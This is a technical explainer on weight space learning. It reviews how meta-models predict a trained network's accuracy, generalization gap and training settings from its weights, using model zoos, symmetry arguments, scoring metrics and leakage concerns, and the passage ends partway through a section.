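# Predicting generalization, accuracy and training hyperparameters from network weights

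## What does it mean to predict a network's properties from its weights?

A trained neural network's weights are a long list of numbers. A second model can take that list as input and estimate how accurate the network is, how much worse it does on new data than on its training data, and how long and with which settings it was trained. A model that takes another network's weights as input is called a meta-model (papers also say metanetwork, neural functional or meta-classifier). Work on meta-models belongs to a young field called weight space learning. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a few papers from 2020 and 2021 among the field's early attempts to learn directly from parameters.

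### Networks and training

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In an image classifier, the last layer gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. As is common, "weights" below means both weights and biases unless the difference matters.

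The weights start out random. Training repeatedly shows the network examples with known answers and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One pass through the training examples is an epoch, and a copy of the weights saved during training is a checkpoint. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts. They include the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments), the learning rate (the size of the adjustments), the method for drawing the random starting weights, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

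Accuracy is the share of examples that a network labels correctly. People usually care about test accuracy, the accuracy on examples not used in training, because a big enough network can memorise its training set. The generalization gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, so a network with 99% accuracy on its training images and 80% on new ones has a gap of 19 percentage points. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) trained 216 convolutional networks (a standard design for images) on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 under different settings, and the gaps ranged from 1 to 35 percentage points.

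### The task, stated formally

The formal version comes from Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*. Fix a source of data, say small photographs with one of ten labels, and draw a training set S from it. Choose hyperparameters λ. Training is then a procedure A that turns these into a list of weights W:

W = A(S, λ)

A network with weights W has a true accuracy Acc(W), the probability that it correctly labels a new example from a fixed data source. Because the source is fixed, W determines Acc(W). A separate test set gives an estimate of Acc(W). With 10,000 test images, this estimate has a standard error of about half a percentage point when the accuracy is near 50%. The goal is a predictor F that takes only W as input and returns a number close to Acc(W).

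To get F, the researchers train K networks, each with different settings, and measure the test accuracy T of each. They fit F to the pairs (W₁, T₁), …, (W_K, T_K) by minimising the mean squared difference between F(W) and T, then check it on networks left out of the fitting.

F never receives an image, but it still depends on the dataset, because every network used to fit it was trained on that dataset. Unterthiner and colleagues test F only on weights that training produces, which are a tiny and unusual subset of all possible lists of numbers. This makes the task much easier than if F had to be right about every list.

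The same method can train F to predict the generalization gap or the training settings, by replacing T with the gap or with λ. Many later meta-models also have two parts. Han and colleagues write this as z = φ(W) followed by y = g(z), where an encoder φ compresses the weights into a short vector z and a predictor g estimates the property from z.

The pairs come from a model zoo, which is a population of systematically trained networks with a record of each one's weights, settings and performance. Unterthiner and colleagues built the Small CNN Zoo, which has about 120,000 image classifiers, roughly 30,000 for each of four datasets. All share one architecture with 4,970 weights, and each has its own randomly drawn hyperparameters. The networks are small because training so many takes a lot of compute, and their size limits their accuracy. The best one reaches 56% on a grayscale version of CIFAR-10.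 Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022), in *Model Zoos*, later released 27 zoos with a total of 50,360 networks, and saved a checkpoint at every epoch. Most of those networks have between about 2,500 and 11,000 weights, though some are ResNet-18s, a widely used image architecture with about 11 million.

### Why not just run the network?

Measuring a network's accuracy on some held-out data is usually better than predicting it from the weights, and Unterthiner and colleagues say it would probably be a very strong baseline. They do without it mainly because predicting accuracy is only an indirect goal. They want to know what information training leaves in the weights, and a predictor that works is evidence that the weights contain information about the network's quality. Using a predictor that relies on data would defeat that purpose.

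There are also practical reasons to predict from weights, though they are weaker. A prediction can take less computation than running a whole test set through the network. Sometimes there is no suitable test set. Public repositories hold huge numbers of trained models, and someone choosing among them may not have their training data. However, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that a meta-model needs a zoo, which takes a lot of computation to train. It adds that performance predictions can be unreliable outside the architectures and data on which researchers have evaluated them, so anyone selecting models this way has to validate the predictor on the intended task first. That validation requires some labelled data, which the approach was meant to avoid.

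A more promising use is forecasting a network's future accuracy, since testing a partly trained network measures only its current accuracy. Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026), in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, fitted predictors of future accuracy to checkpoints from nine zoos and used them to decide which training runs to stop early. In zoos of similar networks, stopping the runs with the lowest current accuracy kept a final network only slightly worse than the best. In zoos with more varied networks, ranking runs by predicted final accuracy worked better than ranking them by current accuracy, and kept a final network almost as good as the best.

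### Different weights, same network

Weights are awkward to use as data because two networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function, and so have the same accuracy.

The smallest useful example has one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. Following the notation of *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), write each hidden neuron as a triple: incoming weight, bias, outgoing weight. Let the neurons be (2, −1, 3) and (−1, 4, 0.5), and let the output have a bias of 1. The network computes

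3 · ReLU(2x − 1) + 0.5 · ReLU(−x + 4) + 1

At x = 2, the hidden neurons give 3 and 2, so the network's output is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. At x = 0, the total in neuron (2, −1, 3) is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The other neuron gives 4, so the network's output is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3.

Permutation symmetry means that swapping the two neurons, along with all their connections, reorders the list of weights but doesn't change the output. The output is a sum, and the swap only rearranges its terms.

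Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weight and bias by a positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weight by c, doesn't change what the neuron contributes to the output. This is called scaling symmetry. For example, with c = 10, the neuron (2, −1, 3) becomes (20, −10, 0.3). At x = 2, its activation rises from 3 to 30, but its contribution is still 0.3 · 30 = 9. At x = 0, its total before ReLU is −10, which ReLU turns into 0 as before. The same holds for every x because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z).

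| Version | First neuron | Second neuron | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = 0 | Mean of all seven numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1, 3) | (−1, 4, 0.5) | 11 | 3 | 1.21 |
| Swapped | (−1, 4, 0.5) | (2, −1, 3) | 11 | 3 | 1.21 |
| Swapped, then rescaled | (−1, 4, 0.5) | (20, −10, 0.3) | 11 | 3 | 2.11 |

The last column matters for meta-models. Summary statistics such as the mean ignore the order of the neurons, so a predictor that uses only those gets permutation symmetry for free. They do change under rescaling. A predictor that takes the raw list, position by position, has neither protection, and can give different answers for two copies of one function. (Some meta-models have these symmetries built in.)

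The number of copies is enormous. A hidden layer of n neurons has n! orderings, where n! = 1 · 2 · … · n. The Small CNN Zoo architecture has three convolutional layers with 16 filters each. Filters are the convolutional counterpart of neurons, so each network has (16!)³, or about 10⁴⁰, equivalent orderings. Scaling adds a continuous range of further copies.

Permutation symmetry holds whatever nonlinear function the neurons use, but scaling symmetry doesn't. In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) point out that scaling symmetry fails for other common choices such as tanh and sigmoid, because multiplying their input by 10 doesn't multiply their output by 10. For ReLU networks, they also prove that within a broad class of well-behaved maps (the quasianalytic ones), combinations of reordering and positive rescaling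 are the only maps of the whole parameter space that leave the network's function unchanged. A particular network can still allow other changes to its weights. For instance, if a ReLU neuron's total never rises above zero, its output is always zero, so its outgoing weight could be anything.

Unterthiner and colleagues write that multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by one positive constant leaves its accuracy unchanged. This is true if there are no biases after the first layer, but with such biases it fails in general, unlike the neuron-by-neuron rescaling. A later layer's inputs have already been scaled by the earlier layers, and its weights scale them again, while its bias is scaled only once. In the example above, multiplying all seven numbers by 10 turns the outputs 11 and 3 into 1010 and 210, which is not a common factor. In a classifier, this change in the balance between weighted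 inputs and biases can change which class scores highest.

### Two ways to score a prediction

The usual score for a predictor of accuracy is R². It compares the predictor's squared errors with those of a lazy rival that always guesses the mean of the true values:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

A perfect predictor has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the mean of the true values has an R² of 0. As Jiang and colleagues note, R² can be negative on networks that weren't used to fit the predictor, even though it is often described as the share of variance explained. It has no lower bound.

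Kendall's τ measures only how well a predictor ranks networks. It is the number of pairs in which the predictor ranks the better network first, minus the number in which it ranks the worse one first, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for a completely reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one, and random guessing gives a value near 0.

Suppose four networks have true accuracies of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and a meta-model predicts 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. All six pairs are in the right order, so τ = 6/6 = 1. But every prediction is 0.3 too low, so the squared errors add up to 4 · 0.09 = 0.36. The true values have a mean of 0.65, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.05, so R² = 1 − 0.36/0.05 = −6.2. The meta-model ranks the networks perfectly, but its accuracy estimates are far worse than predicting the mean every time. Similar errors can easily occur when a predictor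 fitted on one dataset is applied to networks trained on a harder or easier one.

A predictor can also have a high R² but rank networks in the wrong order. Predictions of 0.5, 0.66, 0.64 and 0.8 for the same four networks give an R² of about 0.86, but they swap the middle two, and τ drops to 4/6, or 0.67. For someone deciding which training runs to stop, the order near the cut-off matters most, and Städeli and colleagues warn that two predictors with similar average errors can rank the runs there differently.

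R² also depends heavily on how much accuracy varies within the zoo. Schürholt and colleagues trained one zoo on handwritten digits with identical hyperparameters and 1,000 different random seeds, a seed being the number that fixes every random choice in training. Its test accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. In a companion zoo with varied hyperparameters, where many networks barely learned anything, the standard deviation is 30.7 points. A meta-model with a root-mean-square error of exactly one point in both zoos would have an R² of about 0.999 in the varied zoo and about −0.23 in the uniform one. A meta-model can therefore get a high R² just by telling working networks from broken ones, if the zoo has plenty of both.

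### Leakage through shared seeds

A test on held-out networks is informative only if those networks are new to the meta-model. Leakage occurs when information about the test answers gets into the fitting data, and it is a common failure well beyond this field. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) surveyed the literature and found reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers.

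A similar problem can arise in model zoos. Suppose a researcher trains three networks with each hyperparameter setting, using different seeds, and then splits all the networks at random into a fitting set and a test set. Most test networks will share their setting with a network in the fitting set. If networks with the same setting perform nearly alike, a meta-model can score well by identifying the setting from the weights and predicting the performance it saw for that setting, without learning what makes weights good.

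Unterthiner and colleagues raise this problem with the earlier work of Jiang and colleagues, who predicted the generalization gap from a network's internal responses to its training images. Jiang and colleagues trained two or three networks per setting, depending on the architecture, and scored their predictor on repeated 90/10 splits. According to Unterthiner and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues did not make sure that siblings stayed on the same side of the split. In Jiang and colleagues' collection, the variance of the gap is about 10⁻⁵ between networks that differ only in seed and about 10⁻³ across all networks, which correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.3 and 3 percentage points. A predictor that just looked up a sibling's gap would have an expected squared error of twice the seed variance, 2 · 10⁻⁵, and so an R² of about 0.98. With three networks per setting and a random 90/10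 split, about 99% of the test networks would have a sibling in the training set.

It is less clear whether the shortcut explains the earlier results. Unterthiner and colleagues call this a possibility. The predictor was a linear formula with 20 inputs, which has little capacity to memorise dozens of separate settings, so the lookup figure is better treated as a worst case. A large meta-model with access to every weight would have far more capacity to memorise them.

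The simplest way to keep siblings (networks with the same setting but different seeds) from appearing on both sides of the split is to use one seed per setting, as in the Small CNN Zoo. Another is to put all networks with the same setting on the same side. Schürholt and colleagues wanted several seeds per setting so that users could separate the effect of the seed from that of the hyperparameters. Their split keeps all checkpoints from one training run together, which prevents a more obvious leak, since the weights at epochs 40 and 41 are nearly identical. But they state this rule only for runs, not for settings, so in the zoos with ten seeds per setting, siblings can still end up on both sides.

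Even with a clean split, a meta-model might infer the optimizer and learning rate from the weights and predict accuracy from those. This is a milder problem than leakage, because the method would work just as well on new networks from the same zoo. But its predictions would add no information beyond the training recipe, and a high R² alone can't rule this out.

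## How accurately do simple weight statistics predict test accuracy?

Researchers predicted networks' performance from their weights before the Small CNN Zoo existed. In 2016, Yamada and Morimura looked for a way to stop weak training runs early during hyperparameter searches (*Weight Features for Predicting Future Model Performance of Deep Neural Networks*). Existing methods used only the learning curve, the record of a network's performance so far. Yamada and Morimura computed features from the weights early in training and gave them to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. On three image datasets and several types of convolutional network, this predicted final performance better than the learning curve did. On all three datasets, the most important feature related to how the weights in the last convolutional layers had changed.

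Those features followed a run in progress. Four years later, Unterthiner and colleagues tested whether a single copy of the weights is enough.

### How the Small CNN Zoo was built

In the zoo's shared architecture, the image passes through three convolutional layers, each with 16 filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across their input. The network then averages the responses of each filter in the third layer over the whole image, which leaves 16 numbers, and a final dense layer turns these into ten class scores. That final layer has 160 connection weights and 10 biases, which make up 170 of the network's 4,970 weights.

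The four datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (items of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Unterthiner and colleagues removed the colour from CIFAR-10 and SVHN so that one architecture would work for all four. For each dataset they drew 30,000 combinations of settings at random:

| Setting | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Optimizer | plain gradient descent (SGD), Adam or RMSProp |
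| Learning rate | 0.0005 to 0.05 |
| Weight decay | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² |
| Dropout (share of neurons switched off at random during training) | 0 to 0.7 |
| Method for drawing the starting weights | five common methods |
| Variance of the starting weights | 0.001 to 0.5 |
| Activation function | ReLU or tanh |
| Share of the training images used | 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% |

Each combination used one seed, and all biases started at zero. Every network trained for 86 epochs, whether or not it had stopped improving, because the researchers wanted findings that also hold for networks that were still improving. They discarded only the few runs with numerical failures such as infinite gradients.

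Many of the resulting networks are no better than guessing. On three of the datasets, the most common accuracy is around 10%, which is what random guessing gives with ten equally large classes. On SVHN, the most common accuracy is near 19%, the share of the largest class, because many networks learned to predict that class for every input. The best accuracy on SVHN is 78%.

The networks also don't overfit, even those trained on a tenth of the images. Training and test accuracy are nearly the same throughout the zoo, so a predictor of one effectively predicts the other. Unterthiner and colleagues therefore expect the zoo to be more useful for studying how networks train than how they generalize.

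### From 4,970 weights to 56 numbers

The best-performing features are seven simple statistics, computed separately for each layer's connection weights (the kernel) and its biases: the mean, the variance, and the 0th (minimum), 25th, 50th (median), 75th and 100th (maximum) percentiles. Four layers give 4 · 2 · 7 = 56 numbers.

Suppose a layer's kernel had only five weights: 0.2, −0.4, 0.8, 0 and −0.1. They add up to 0.5, so the mean is 0.1. Their distances from the mean are 0.1, −0.5, 0.7, −0.1 and −0.2. The squares of these add up to 0.8, and dividing by five gives a variance of 0.16. For the percentiles, sort the weights:

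−0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.8

With five values, the percentiles fall exactly on the sorted entries. The seven features are therefore 0.1, 0.16, −0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.8.

The percentiles list every weight in this toy case, but in a real layer they leave out nearly all the information. Each of the two later convolutional layers has 2,304 kernel weights, which the features reduce to seven numbers. These numbers don't record which neurons each weight connects. They stay the same when neurons are reordered, as they should, but also when all the weights within a layer are shuffled at random, which would normally ruin the network. A predictor that uses these features would give the ruined network the same score as the original. This does no harm in the zoo, because training doesn't produce shuffled networks, but it means that the predictor can only measure how closely the overall distribution of weights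 matches what is typical of good networks, and can't test whether the network computes anything sensible.

### Three predictors

Unterthiner and colleagues compared three kinds of predictor, fitting them on 15,000 networks per dataset and testing them on the other 15,000 or so.

The logit-linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds the results and a constant to get z, and returns 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1. Raising a given feature always moves the prediction in the same direction, whatever the values of the other features.

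Gradient-boosted trees are more flexible. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the variance of the third layer's kernel is above 0.02, and returns a number that depends on the results. Boosting adds up the outputs of many trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

The third predictor was a fully connected neural network with three to nine layers.

All three predictors are sensitive to their settings, so the researchers tried 1,000 configurations for every combination of predictor, feature set and dataset. To choose among them, they used cross-validation, splitting the 15,000 fitting networks into three parts and checking each configuration on the part left out of its fitting. They used the test networks only once, at the end, to score the chosen configuration.

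### The scores

The trees did as well as the neural network or better in most cases. Their R² scores on the test networks were:

| Input to the trees | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer statistics (56 numbers) | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All raw weights (4,970 numbers) | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Per-layer norms (8 numbers) | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
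| Whole-network statistics (7 numbers) | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Hyperparameters only | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |

A norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, computed separately for each layer's kernel and biases. Eight such norms are enough to predict test accuracy with an R² of at least 0.96 on every dataset.

An R² of 0.984 on CIFAR-10 means a root-mean-square error of about 1.5 percentage points, and 0.993 on MNIST means about 2.5 points. The MNIST predictor has larger errors despite its higher R² because accuracy varies more on MNIST, with a standard deviation of about 30 points compared with about 11.5 on CIFAR-10. These standard deviations are estimated from the squared errors that Unterthiner and colleagues report for predictions from the learning rate alone. The learning rate predicts almost nothing (R² between 0.015 and 0.035), so those squared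 errors are close to the variance in accuracy.

An error of 1.5 points is about what you would get by estimating the accuracy of a middling network from 1,000 labelled test images. That is impressive for a method that never uses an image. The error is probably larger for networks that learned something, because many of the networks sit at chance level and should be easy to recognise, which would lower the average.

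Rankings were good but further from perfect. When the trees ranked test networks from the dataset they were fitted on, Kendall's τ was 0.92 on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on SVHN. The reason τ is lower on SVHN, even though R² is 0.986, may be that many of its networks have accuracies near 19%. The order of these networks is mostly noise, and mixing them up barely increases the squared error.

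The choice of predictor matters a lot. On CIFAR-10 with per-layer statistics, the logit-linear model reached 0.727, against 0.980 for the neural network and 0.984 for the trees. Its typical error was 6 points, compared with 1.5 for the other two. With whole-network statistics, the linear model's score fell to 0.186. A weighted sum therefore misses much of the information in the statistics. One plausible reason is that moderate values are often best. Weights that have barely moved from a tiny start and weights that have grown very large both tend to mean low accuracy, and a linear model can't predict the highest accuracy for values in the middle.

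A predictor might merely infer the hyperparameters from the weights, and the hyperparameter row helps test this. Trees given the hyperparameters directly explain over 90% of the variance in test accuracy, so most of the differences between networks in this zoo come from these settings. The per-layer statistics still do better on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 they leave 1.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.6% for the hyperparameters. This suggests that the statistics also capture how a particular run turned out. But Unterthiner and colleagues point out that the hyperparameters determine the accuracy exactly when the training data and seed are fixed. The hyperparameters might therefore predict less well only because 15,000 examples are too few to learn how they interact.

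### Why 56 numbers can beat the 4,970 they come from

The statistics contain no information that the raw weights lack, so an ideal learner with unlimited examples would do at least as well with the raw weights, and probably better. With only 15,000 examples, a predictor's performance depends on how easily it can find the signal in its input.

Suppose good networks have third-layer weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, and bad ones have a standard deviation of 0.3, with all weights drawn from a bell curve around zero. A single weight of 0.05 would be unremarkable in either kind of network. But the variance of all 2,304 kernel weights is 0.01 in good networks and 0.09 in bad ones, and a sample of that size gives the variance to within about √(2/2,304), or 3%, so the variance alone separates the two kinds without error. The trees could in principle reconstruct it from the raw list of weights,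 but each path through a tree had at most 15 splits, each on a single weight. They would have to combine a huge number of splits that each carry little information about the variance.

Percentiles are harder still, because computing them means sorting the list. Unterthiner and colleagues presume that neither the trees nor the neural network had the capacity to learn to sort. They also point to the number of inputs. A predictor with more inputs generally needs more examples, because it is more likely that some input will match the accuracies by chance.

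Neuron order also makes it harder to predict accuracy from raw weights. The simple statistics ignore the order, but a predictor fitted to raw weights has to learn from examples that the order doesn't matter, and its training data includes only one ordering of each network.

Summarizing the weights can also discard too much information, as the scores for whole-network statistics show. The kernels of the second and third convolutional layers make up 93% of the weights, so they dominate any statistic computed over the whole network. The 58 biases make up about 1% and barely affect the mean or the quartiles. Computing statistics separately for each layer, with biases apart from kernels, preserves differences that pooling loses.

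### Do the results hold beyond tiny networks?

These results date from 2020 and come from networks that were tiny even then. Unterthiner and colleagues repeated the test on 20,000 fully connected networks, half trained on CIFAR-10 and half on SVHN, but these were also small, with 8 to 64 neurons per hidden layer. Within each size and dataset, τ was between 0.905 and 0.942. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) argues that most evaluations still use small networks far removed from the ones people deploy. It also criticises the ResNet-18 zoo from the 2022 *Model Zoos* collection because the networks differ only in their seeds, so predicting a property from the weights amounts to predicting seed noise. Its replacement includes zoos of ResNet-18s and vision transformers (image models built on the architecture behind most language models) with deliberately varied settings, and the transformers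 have up to 86 million weights.

Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025) ran a test on ResNet-18s with varied settings in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*. They built 12 zoos with about 2,500 networks, designed to range from underfitted to well-trained to overfitted. They varied layer width and the noisiness of training, which they controlled through the batch size (the number of examples per weight update) or the learning rate, and trained three seeds for each combination.

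In a small pilot experiment, they computed per-layer statistics such as means and quintiles for the ResNet-18s and fitted a linear predictor to them. Besides test accuracy and the generalization gap, they tried to predict three less familiar properties. Sharpness is how strongly the training loss curves upwards around the network's weights. Output similarity compares the outputs of two separately trained networks. Mode connectivity measures whether a path of low loss through weight space joins two such networks. The R² scores on held-out networks were:

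| Training data | Test accuracy | Generalization gap | Sharpness | Output similarity | Mode connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.13 | −2.93 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

Test accuracy was the most predictable property on three of the four datasets, with scores around 0.9, but its score on CIFAR-10 was only 0.54. The gap and the sharpness were moderately predictable. Output similarity was predicted poorly on every dataset, which makes sense because it depends on two networks and the predictor sees the weights of only one. Mode connectivity also depends on two networks, and its scores varied widely. It was the most predictable property on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its squared errors were almost four times as large as those from always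 guessing the mean.

The drop from 0.98 to 0.9 or 0.54 shouldn't be attributed to the larger networks, because the predictor and the number of examples also differed. Schürholt and colleagues used a linear predictor, and their scores are not so different from the 0.727 to 0.920 that the logit-linear model of 2020 reached with per-layer statistics. They also had far fewer examples, with 192 training runs in each of the CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet zoos, compared with 15,000 networks for fitting in the Small CNN Zoo. On the other hand, they trained three seeds per hyperparameter combination, so the scores would be too high if networks differing only in seed ended up on both sides of the split. The pilot shows that simple statistics still carry a strong signal about accuracy in a standard architecture, but it doesn't establish how strong that signal is.

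### Recurrent networks

The statistics also work on networks that don't process images. In *Universal Neural Functionals*, Zhou, Finn and Harrison (2024) trained 10,000 recurrent networks, which read their input one character at a time and carry a memory from step to step, to do arithmetic by completing strings such as "15+20=". Each network had its own learning rate and batch size. Zhou and colleagues predicted the share of new problems each network got right, using 8,000 networks for fitting and 1,000 for testing.

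Their baseline computes the same seven statistics for every block of weights and passes them to a six-layer neural network. Later papers call this kind of predictor StatNN and treat it as the standard baseline. Here it reached a τ of 0.884, which means it ordered about 94% of all pairs of networks correctly, ignoring ties. A much more elaborate meta-model that reads the raw weights and respects neuron symmetry reached 0.897, which corrects the order of fewer than one pair in a hundred. The difference is well beyond the reported error margins but small for the added complexity.

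Since only the learning rate and batch size were deliberately varied, a predictor given just those two numbers might also have done well. Zhou and colleagues compare StatNN only with their own meta-model, so it is unclear how much using the weights improves on predicting from the learning rate and batch size alone.

### Forecasting with statistics in 2026

Städeli and colleagues recently returned to the problem that Yamada and Morimura started with. They took checkpoints of partly trained networks and computed the means, variances, percentiles and ranges of the weights, along with the changes since earlier checkpoints. They then fitted gradient-boosted trees and other predictors to these statistics. Some versions also used the accuracy and loss up to that point.

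For forecasts five epochs ahead, the best predictor that used weight statistics beat LCNet, an established method that extrapolates learning curves, in all nine zoos. It reduced error by a median of 21.5%. It also beat the best predictor based on SANE, an encoder that learns to compress weights and reconstruct them, in six of the nine. For accuracy at the end of training, the SANE predictor did better in six of the nine. Hand-picked statistics are thus still competitive with learned encoders, at least over short horizons.

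For deciding which runs to stop, the statistics helped in the three zoos of ResNet-18s and vision transformers, where accuracies vary widely:

| Runs ranked by | Accuracy lost, in points | Share of the truly best networks among the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Current accuracy | 6.4 | 11% |
| Forecast from accuracy and loss history | 0.51 | 20% |
| Forecast from weight statistics | 0.18 | 67% |
| Forecast from both | 0.17 | 72% |

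The accuracy lost is the difference in accuracy between the best network in the whole population and the best one that survived. Most of the improvement came from forecasting with the history alone. Adding weight statistics removed about two thirds of the remaining loss and kept many more of the best networks. In the six zoos of small convolutional networks, ranking by current accuracy lost 0.51 points and forecasting from the history lost 0.40, but adding weight statistics to the history raised the loss to 0.54.

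Städeli and colleagues suggest that weight statistics may predict accuracy partly because they encode width or training settings, which are the main differences between networks in some of these zoos. Width is easy to detect because common initialization methods draw smaller starting weights for wider layers, and wider networks are often more accurate. In the CIFAR-10 zoo of ResNet-18s with different widths, the trees with weight statistics kept 99% of the truly best networks, as one would expect if they were only picking the right widths. Width may also partly explain the scores of around 0.9 in the phase-transition zoos, where it varies too. Städeli and colleagues say that a baseline with direct access to the configuration is needed to tell whether weight statistics predict accuracy beyond what the configuration alone predicts.

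## Which features of the weights carry the prediction?

An R² of 0.98 doesn't show what a predictor relies on. To narrow this down, Unterthiner and colleagues refitted their trees on selected parts of the weights, inspected networks by hand, and altered the weights of test networks to see how much the predictions changed.

### Which layers matter

These are the R² scores on held-out networks, with the scores for all layers repeated for comparison:

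| Input to the trees | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, first layer (160) | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.959 | 0.936 |
| Raw weights, second layer (2,320) | 0.966 | 0.975 | 0.926 | 0.895 |
| Raw weights, third layer (2,320) | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.928 | 0.900 |
| Raw weights, last layer (170) | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| Raw weights, all layers (4,970) | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
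| All raw weights plus hyperparameters | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.979 | 0.978 |
| Statistics, last layer (14) | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Statistics, first and last layers (28) | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Statistics, all layers (56) | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |

The last layer holds about 3% of the weights, but its raw weights predict accuracy almost as well as all 4,970. Even the least predictive layer explains nearly 90% of the variance, so the signal is spread through the whole network. Some of the difference between layers could come from their size, because the two middle layers have about 14 times as many weights as the others, and with 15,000 examples, extra inputs make the signal harder to find.

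Statistics work better than raw weights for the whole network but worse for the last layer alone. Unterthiner and colleagues call this curious and don't explain it. One possible reason is that the order of the outputs is fixed. Training can put a useful filter in any of the 16 positions of a hidden layer, but the bias for "cat" is in the same place in every CIFAR-10 network. Statistics of the last layer discard these positions, while the raw weights keep them, and 170 inputs are few enough for the trees to use.

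Adding the hyperparameters to the raw weights raises the scores slightly, by 0.002 to 0.009, although the text of the paper reports no improvement. On CIFAR-10, the unexplained variance falls from 3.0% to 2.1%. But per-layer statistics without hyperparameters leave only 1.6% unexplained, so the gain may just make up for information that the trees failed to extract from the raw weights. Adding the hyperparameters to the statistics would be a more informative test, but the paper does not include it.

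The last layer isn't the most informative part of every architecture. For *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) built a zoo of more than 125,000 checkpoints of small transformers that either classify MNIST digits or sort AG News articles by topic. Each network has an embedding layer that encodes the input, two transformer blocks, and a classifier that outputs the class scores. On MNIST, their meta-model reached a Kendall's τ of 0.905 with all the weights, 0.902 with the transformer blocks alone, 0.847 with the classifier alone and 0.424 with the embedding alone. However, the meta-model has a module designed for the transformer blocks and only a plain neural network for the classifier, so its design may explain part of the gap between those two.

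### Biases that move away from zero

Unterthiner and colleagues examined whether the predictions could be reduced to a simple rule. They counted how often the trees split on each weight, tested features one at a time, and tried LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. On all four datasets the trees relied heavily on the last layer, and its biases seemed slightly more important than its connection weights. But these informal experiments produced no clear and consistent signal.

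This failure has two plausible explanations. LASSO can only find linear relationships, and the linear predictor had already missed much of the signal. Split counts are hard to interpret when many weights carry nearly the same information, because the trees can split on any of them.

The researchers then inspected the CIFAR-10 networks by hand and noticed that accuracy often rises with the range of the biases (the largest minus the smallest) in the first and last layers. Plotting each network by these two ranges separated networks of different quality surprisingly well. Networks trained with plain gradient descent (SGD) mostly fell along a line and were much less accurate than those trained with Adam or RMSProp.

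The Adam and RMSProp networks formed two distinct groups, one with high accuracy and one close to chance. The largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in all the networks close to chance and above 0.1 in all the accurate ones.

All biases in the zoo start at zero, so their size partly reflects how far training has moved them. For failed CIFAR-10 networks, there is another reason to expect small output biases. A network that has learned nothing from the images can only use its output biases to match the class frequencies. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so the best it can do is keep the biases equal, which they already are when they start at zero.

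The same cut-off probably wouldn't work on SVHN, where the largest class has about 19% of the images and the other nine average 9% each. Classifiers usually give each class a probability proportional to e^score. A network whose output didn't depend on the image would therefore minimise its error with a bias for the largest class about ln(19/9), or 0.75, above the average of the others. Its largest bias would be well above 0.1 even though it had learned nothing about house numbers. Unterthiner and colleagues offer the bias patterns only as a source of hypotheses and claim no particular significance for them.

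### Do the predictors only tell failed networks from working ones?

If one bias can identify the failed networks, much of the high R² might come from this easy distinction. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the networks in a zoo have an accuracy of exactly 10%, and the other half average 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points. A predictor that can only tell which half a network belongs to will predict 10% or 50%, and its R² will be about 0.99.

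The mean accuracy in this zoo is 30%, and both group averages are 20 points away from it, which contributes 20² = 400 to the variance. The spread within the working half contributes 3²/2 = 4.5, so the total variance is 404.5. The predictor explains all of the variance between the groups and none of the variance within them:

R² = 400/404.5 ≈ 0.99

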